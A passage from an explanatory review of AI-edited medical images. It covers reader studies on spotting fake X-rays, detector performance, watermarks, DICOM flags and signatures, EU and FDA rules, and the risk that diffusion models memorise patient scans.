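Avoiding this circularity requires real scans that the model wasn't trained on. Researchers could fit the causal model to one cohort and test whether the effects in its edited scans also appear in patients from another. They can also check regions for which the model received no target. Puglisi and colleagues did this for the thalamus and the fluid around the brain, whose volumes BrLP's statistical model doesn't supply, by comparing BrLP's predictions with real follow-up scans. BrLP's advantage over the earlier models was about as large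 there as in the regions with a target. To test a supposed biomarker, researchers could similarly use the edited brains to form hypotheses, name the region and the expected change in advance, and then measure that change in new patients.

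## Telling edited images from real scans

Diagnosing patients and checking a supposed biomarker in new ones both require real scans. An edited scan is easy to mistake for a real one because most of the image comes from a real scan.

### How an edit could pass for a scan

Suppose a radiologist digitally removes the effusion from the 60-year-old woman's X-ray to show a student, and saves the result beside the original. If the program copies the file's header, the edited image will carry her name, the date and the model of the X-ray machine. A colleague who opens the wrong file could conclude that the fluid has gone. A similar mistake could spoil a research dataset. If a team publishes its training images without separating real from edited, the next team may count each edited image as another patient.

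Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, argue that whether an artificial image is a problem depends on what people claim it is, not only on its pixels. An artificial X-ray is legitimate if its maker declares it as extra training data, but it becomes false evidence if someone submits it as the record of an examination, because no examination took place.

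Edited images could also be used for fraud. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* that people could alter their own normal chest X-rays to show a disease, then use them to claim insurance or disability benefits. Planting a fake in a hospital's archive is harder. In *The Real Deal on Synthetic Images* (Zimmer, 2026), the radiologist Bradley Erickson explains that an attacker would need access to the internal network and would have to impersonate a scanner. He and another radiologist, John Mongan, think it would be easier to alter the written results. Claimants who supply their own images don't have to break into a hospital's network, so fraud is probably more likely in insurance claims than inside a hospital.

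### What radiologists notice

In a study published in *Radiology* in March 2026, Tordjman and colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them real. According to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), the radiologists didn't know the study's purpose when they first rated the technical quality of a set that mixed real X-rays of various body parts with images from ChatGPT. When the researchers then asked if anything seemed unusual, only 7 of the 17 (41%) had noticed AI-generated images.

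Once the radiologists knew that some images were artificial, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. On a second set, which contained chest X-rays from RoentGen, they averaged 70%, with scores from 62% to 78%, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). Radiologists with more years of experience did no better.

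The researchers gave the same task to four multimodal models, which accept both images and text. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) lists their accuracy on the ChatGPT set as 85.1% for GPT-4o, 82.5% for GPT-5, 59.1% for Llama 4 Maverick and 56.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o had generated the fakes in that set. On the RoentGen set, its accuracy fell to 75.5%, and the four models ranged from 52% to 89%. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, though newer fakes may also be harder to spot.

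The fake images often looked too perfect. Bones were too smooth, spines too straight, lungs too symmetrical and blood vessels too uniform, and fractures were unusually clean.

The study is only indirectly relevant to edited scans, because the models generated all the fakes from scratch. Many of the clues that reveal those fakes would be missing from an edited scan. For example, a patient's slightly crooked spine will still be crooked after a model removes her effusion.

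Wang and colleagues compared fake X-rays generated from text alone with fakes made by editing a real X-ray. They took the findings from the radiology reports of 320 patients with an enlarged heart, a pneumothorax, an effusion or pneumonia. Two general-purpose image models then generated images of each patient's disease, both from the text alone and by editing a normal X-ray of someone else of the same sex and similar age. Four radiologists judged the fakes one at a time, mixed with the 320 patients' real X-rays. The table shows how many fakes they recognised.

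| | Made from text alone | Made from a real X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-image-2 | 48.7% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.5% | 37.8% |
| Both models | 56.1% | 34.0% |

The radiologists also mistook 7.6% of the real X-rays for fakes. Averaging their accuracy on real images and on fake images gives 74% for the fakes made from text, close to the 75% in Tordjman and colleagues' study, but only 63% for the edits. Edits of real scans were therefore harder to spot, which fits the high realism ratings of RoentMod's edits.

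Both models probably redrew much more than the disease. On a scale where 1 means identical, the edited X-rays had an average similarity to the originals of 0.68 for the GPT model and 0.61 for the Gemini model. An editor that leaves most of the X-ray untouched might fool radiologists even more often.

A comparison image helped radiologists spot edits they had missed. The researchers showed each missed edit again beside a real X-ray of the patient whose disease it imitated. Radiologists then picked out the fake 79% of the time for the GPT model and 84% for the Gemini model, although individual rates ranged from 61% to 98%. Hospitals often have earlier X-rays of the same patient, which might make an even better comparison, but the study didn't test that.

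Four fifths of the images in the study were fake, a far higher share than in normal practice. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 X-rays an insurer receives are edited. At the rates in the study, a radiologist would catch 34 of them and wrongly flag about 7,600 real ones. Radiologists who expected few fakes would probably flag fewer images, both real and edited.

### Software that detects edits

In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on edited scans. They started with 30,000 real chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina. They then used ten image editors to add disease to healthy scans and remove it from others, producing 60,000 fakes. The detector, a model that handles both images and text, marks the area that looks edited, then outputs its reasoning and a verdict.

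The detector was right on 99.2% of test images, compared with 69.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, which was given only written hints about what to look for. Leaving images from four of the ten editors out of the training data lowered accuracy to 93.9%. Accuracy on those four editors must have fallen further, because the test still included fakes from the other six.

*MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026), a later paper by two of the same researchers, reports much worse results under more realistic conditions. The detector still caught 99% of the fakes but also flagged 40% of authentic scans as fake. Its overall accuracy was 77% on images from a new family of editors and 59% on images distorted by resizing, printing and recompression.

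Chen and Feng then let the detector improve itself over 20 rounds without retraining it. In each round, it examined its mistakes on 40 labelled images, wrote notes for future use and programmed small image-analysis tools. The system kept a change only if it passed a test on separate images. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 87.9% on 4,000 new images, and from 59.0% to 70.5% on distorted images. The best configuration still flagged about a fifth of real scans. The method also needs images already known to be real or fake, and a hospital would have few confirmed fakes.

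Detectors may generalise poorly because they often respond to a faint trace across the whole image rather than to the edit itself. Many diffusion editors leave this trace because they pass the entire image through an autoencoder, including areas that the edit didn't change. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) found that leading detectors of AI-generated images rely largely on this trace. When the researchers restored the original pixels outside the edited area, the detectors largely failed, and training designed to fix this helped only partly.

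Their tests did not focus on medical scans, but the finding matters for counterfactual editing because some editors, such as Afaq and Raza's, already restore the original pixels. Restoring them makes the edit a better counterfactual, but probably also makes it harder to detect.

Shahriyar and colleagues tested how well software could screen X-rays for fakes before they entered a research dataset. They trained a detector on real X-rays from the NIH-14 collection and fakes from one generator. It caught 93.5% of 5,000 fakes from a second generator and flagged only 4.8% of real NIH-14 X-rays. But it also flagged 59.4% of 957 real X-rays from Indiana, and 82% of the real NIH-14 X-rays after they were saved as compressed JPEG files. All of these fakes were made from scratch, so edited scans may well be harder to catch.

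When the researchers combined the detector with an automatic check of image quality, the two let through 152 of the 5,000 fakes and rejected 29% of the real NIH-14 X-rays. The quality check passed 83% of the X-rays taken from back to front but only 48% of those taken from front to back, which include bedside images of patients too ill to stand. Screening a dataset this way could remove many of the sickest patients. A detector may be useful for choosing images to investigate, but a positive result alone is weak evidence of fraud.

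### Labels, watermarks and signatures

A visible label such as "AI-edited" is the simplest protection against accidentally mistaking an edited image for a real scan. It requires no special software and remains visible in screenshots. However, anyone can crop it out, and a label placed where it can't be cropped out might cover part of the anatomy.

DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, has had a "Synthetic Data" field since 2024. DICOM's *Add Synthetic Data Flag* (2024) defines the value YES as meaning that "some or all of the content of this instance was made artificially", so the flag can mark edited scans as well as fully synthetic ones. Any image derived from a flagged one should carry the flag too. The field is optional, so a scan without it may still be artificial, and the flag is lost if someone exports the image as an ordinary picture file. The proposal leaves out deliberate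 deception because anyone who wanted to mislead doctors would ignore the flag.

An invisible watermark is a faint pixel pattern that software can recognise. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes the watermark that Google puts in all its AI-generated images, and OpenAI uses it too, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026). The Gemini fakes in Wang and colleagues' study therefore probably carried a watermark that the radiologists couldn't see.

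Watermarks stay with the image when the header is lost, but *Signing Right Away* (2025) notes that compression or even simple cropping can destroy them. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can also leave the watermark out. A watermark could also become a shortcut for a diagnostic model. If most of the training images with an effusion were edits, the model might learn to treat the watermark as a sign of fluid.

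A cryptographic signature protects the real scan instead of marking the fake one. When the machine takes the X-ray, it uses a secret key to compute a code from the image. If anyone later changes a pixel, the code no longer matches, however realistic the edit looks. RSNA mentions a proposal to link these signatures to the technologist who takes the X-ray.

Signatures also have limits. *Signing Right Away* points out that a signature computed in software covers only the data the software receives, so a fake inserted beforehand gets a valid signature. Older scans have no signature at all. Researchers also remove patients' names and often convert the files before sharing them, which can invalidate the signature, so a trusted party would have to sign the new version.

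*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) describes a related problem with Content Credentials, a standard for attaching signed information about a file's origin. Users can easily remove this information, so its absence is suspicious only if all real images carry it, which is far from the case in hospitals.

A simpler check is also possible for edited scans, which can be compared with the original image if it still exists, as it usually does. An insurer that doubts a claimant's X-ray could ask the hospital for the original. For research data, Shahriyar and colleagues recommend recording each image's source and permitted use separately from any judgement about its pixels. In a small demonstration, a system that used such a record rejected every X-ray submitted as a real examination without proof, but accepted artificial ones declared as training data. This approach depends on someone verifying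 the source.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate or manipulate images to mark the output in a machine-readable way. People and organisations that use such systems must disclose deepfakes (Kovalchuk, 2026, *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*). Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Ball's main criticism is that people looking at an image learn nothing from a machine-readable mark.

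The Act doesn't apply to AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, or to their output. This probably exempts many counterfactual editors while they are used only for research, although people outside research can get their images from published datasets.

The Act's stricter duties for high-risk AI start later. According to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

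The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies, and it classifies software by its intended purpose. A program that edits X-rays for teaching is generally not a medical device. The same program sold to help doctors diagnose an effusion would be a medical device, and it would normally need an independent assessment before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also considers intended use. A hospital that used a teaching tool to make decisions about patients would therefore be relying on software that nobody had assessed for that purpose.

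FDA scientists have also written about using artificial images to develop AI. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (Sizikova, Badal and colleagues, 2024) discusses using them when cost, privacy limits or the rarity of a disease makes real scans hard to collect. The paper is a scientific review, so it doesn't establish what evidence the FDA would accept from a developer.

It is unclear whether any regulator has authorised a counterfactual imaging tool for patient care. RoentMod, PRISM, InstructX2X and RadCF are research models, but a commercial product could include a similar function under another name.

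### An edit can still identify the patient

A counterfactual image is an edited scan of a real patient, so it lacks the privacy advantage that makes hospitals hope to share wholly artificial scans. Preserving the patient's ribs, heart and old fracture more closely makes the image more useful as a counterfactual, but also easier to match with the patient's other X-rays. An edit that changed the anatomy enough to hide the patient's identity would no longer show what that patient's own chest would have looked like.

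Removing a patient's name from an edited image does not rule out re-identification. *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier networks that could re-identify patients from chest X-rays. Such a network needs another image of the same person for comparison, so the danger is greatest when someone has both the shared edits and a set of named scans. EU data protection law covers information about any identifiable person, even when that information is an image labelled synthetic.

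Editing a scan can also expose the original image. A doctor who asks a commercial model to remove an effusion has to upload the patient's X-ray, and Mongan warns in Zimmer's article that a company such as OpenAI may keep a copy.

A generative model can also leak scans of the people in its training data. Dar and colleagues trained diffusion models on four image collections, generated as many images with each model as it had been trained on, and searched them for copies of the training images. They used a separate network to convert every image into a list of numbers, which let them recognise copies that were flipped, rotated or slightly different in contrast.

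On average, the models had memorised 37.2% of the training scans, and 68.7% of the generated images were copies. For 10,000 chest X-rays, the figures were 32.6% and 54.5%. Two models trained on 1,000 brain MRI scans had memorised 24.8% and 30.8% of them. These numbers include some false matches, because the researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of the training scans would count as copied even if the generated images were real scans of other people. The measured rates are far higher than 5%.

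A GAN trained on the same X-rays produced hardly any copies, though radiologists rated its images slightly lower. The diffusion models memorised less when they had more training data, smaller networks or randomly altered training images, and more when they were trained for too long.

Patients with unusual scans may be at greater risk. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* found that artificial tumours resembled the training data more closely than artificial healthy anatomy did. Because a tumour's shape and position are often distinctive, a copied tumour could be easier to trace to a patient.

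Dar and colleagues studied models that generate whole images, so their percentages don't apply directly to edits. But an editing model that removes the woman's effusion could fill the space with lung tissue it has memorised from someone else's X-ray. The edited image would then contain identifiable anatomy from two patients, while the file would name only one of them.

RoentGen's developers treat the model somewhat like patient data. According to Zimmer, researchers who want its weights must sign a data agreement and take the same course as those who want the MIMIC-CXR scans. More than 300 researchers have received the weights. The agreement restricts the images they generate only if the developers included a term that does so.
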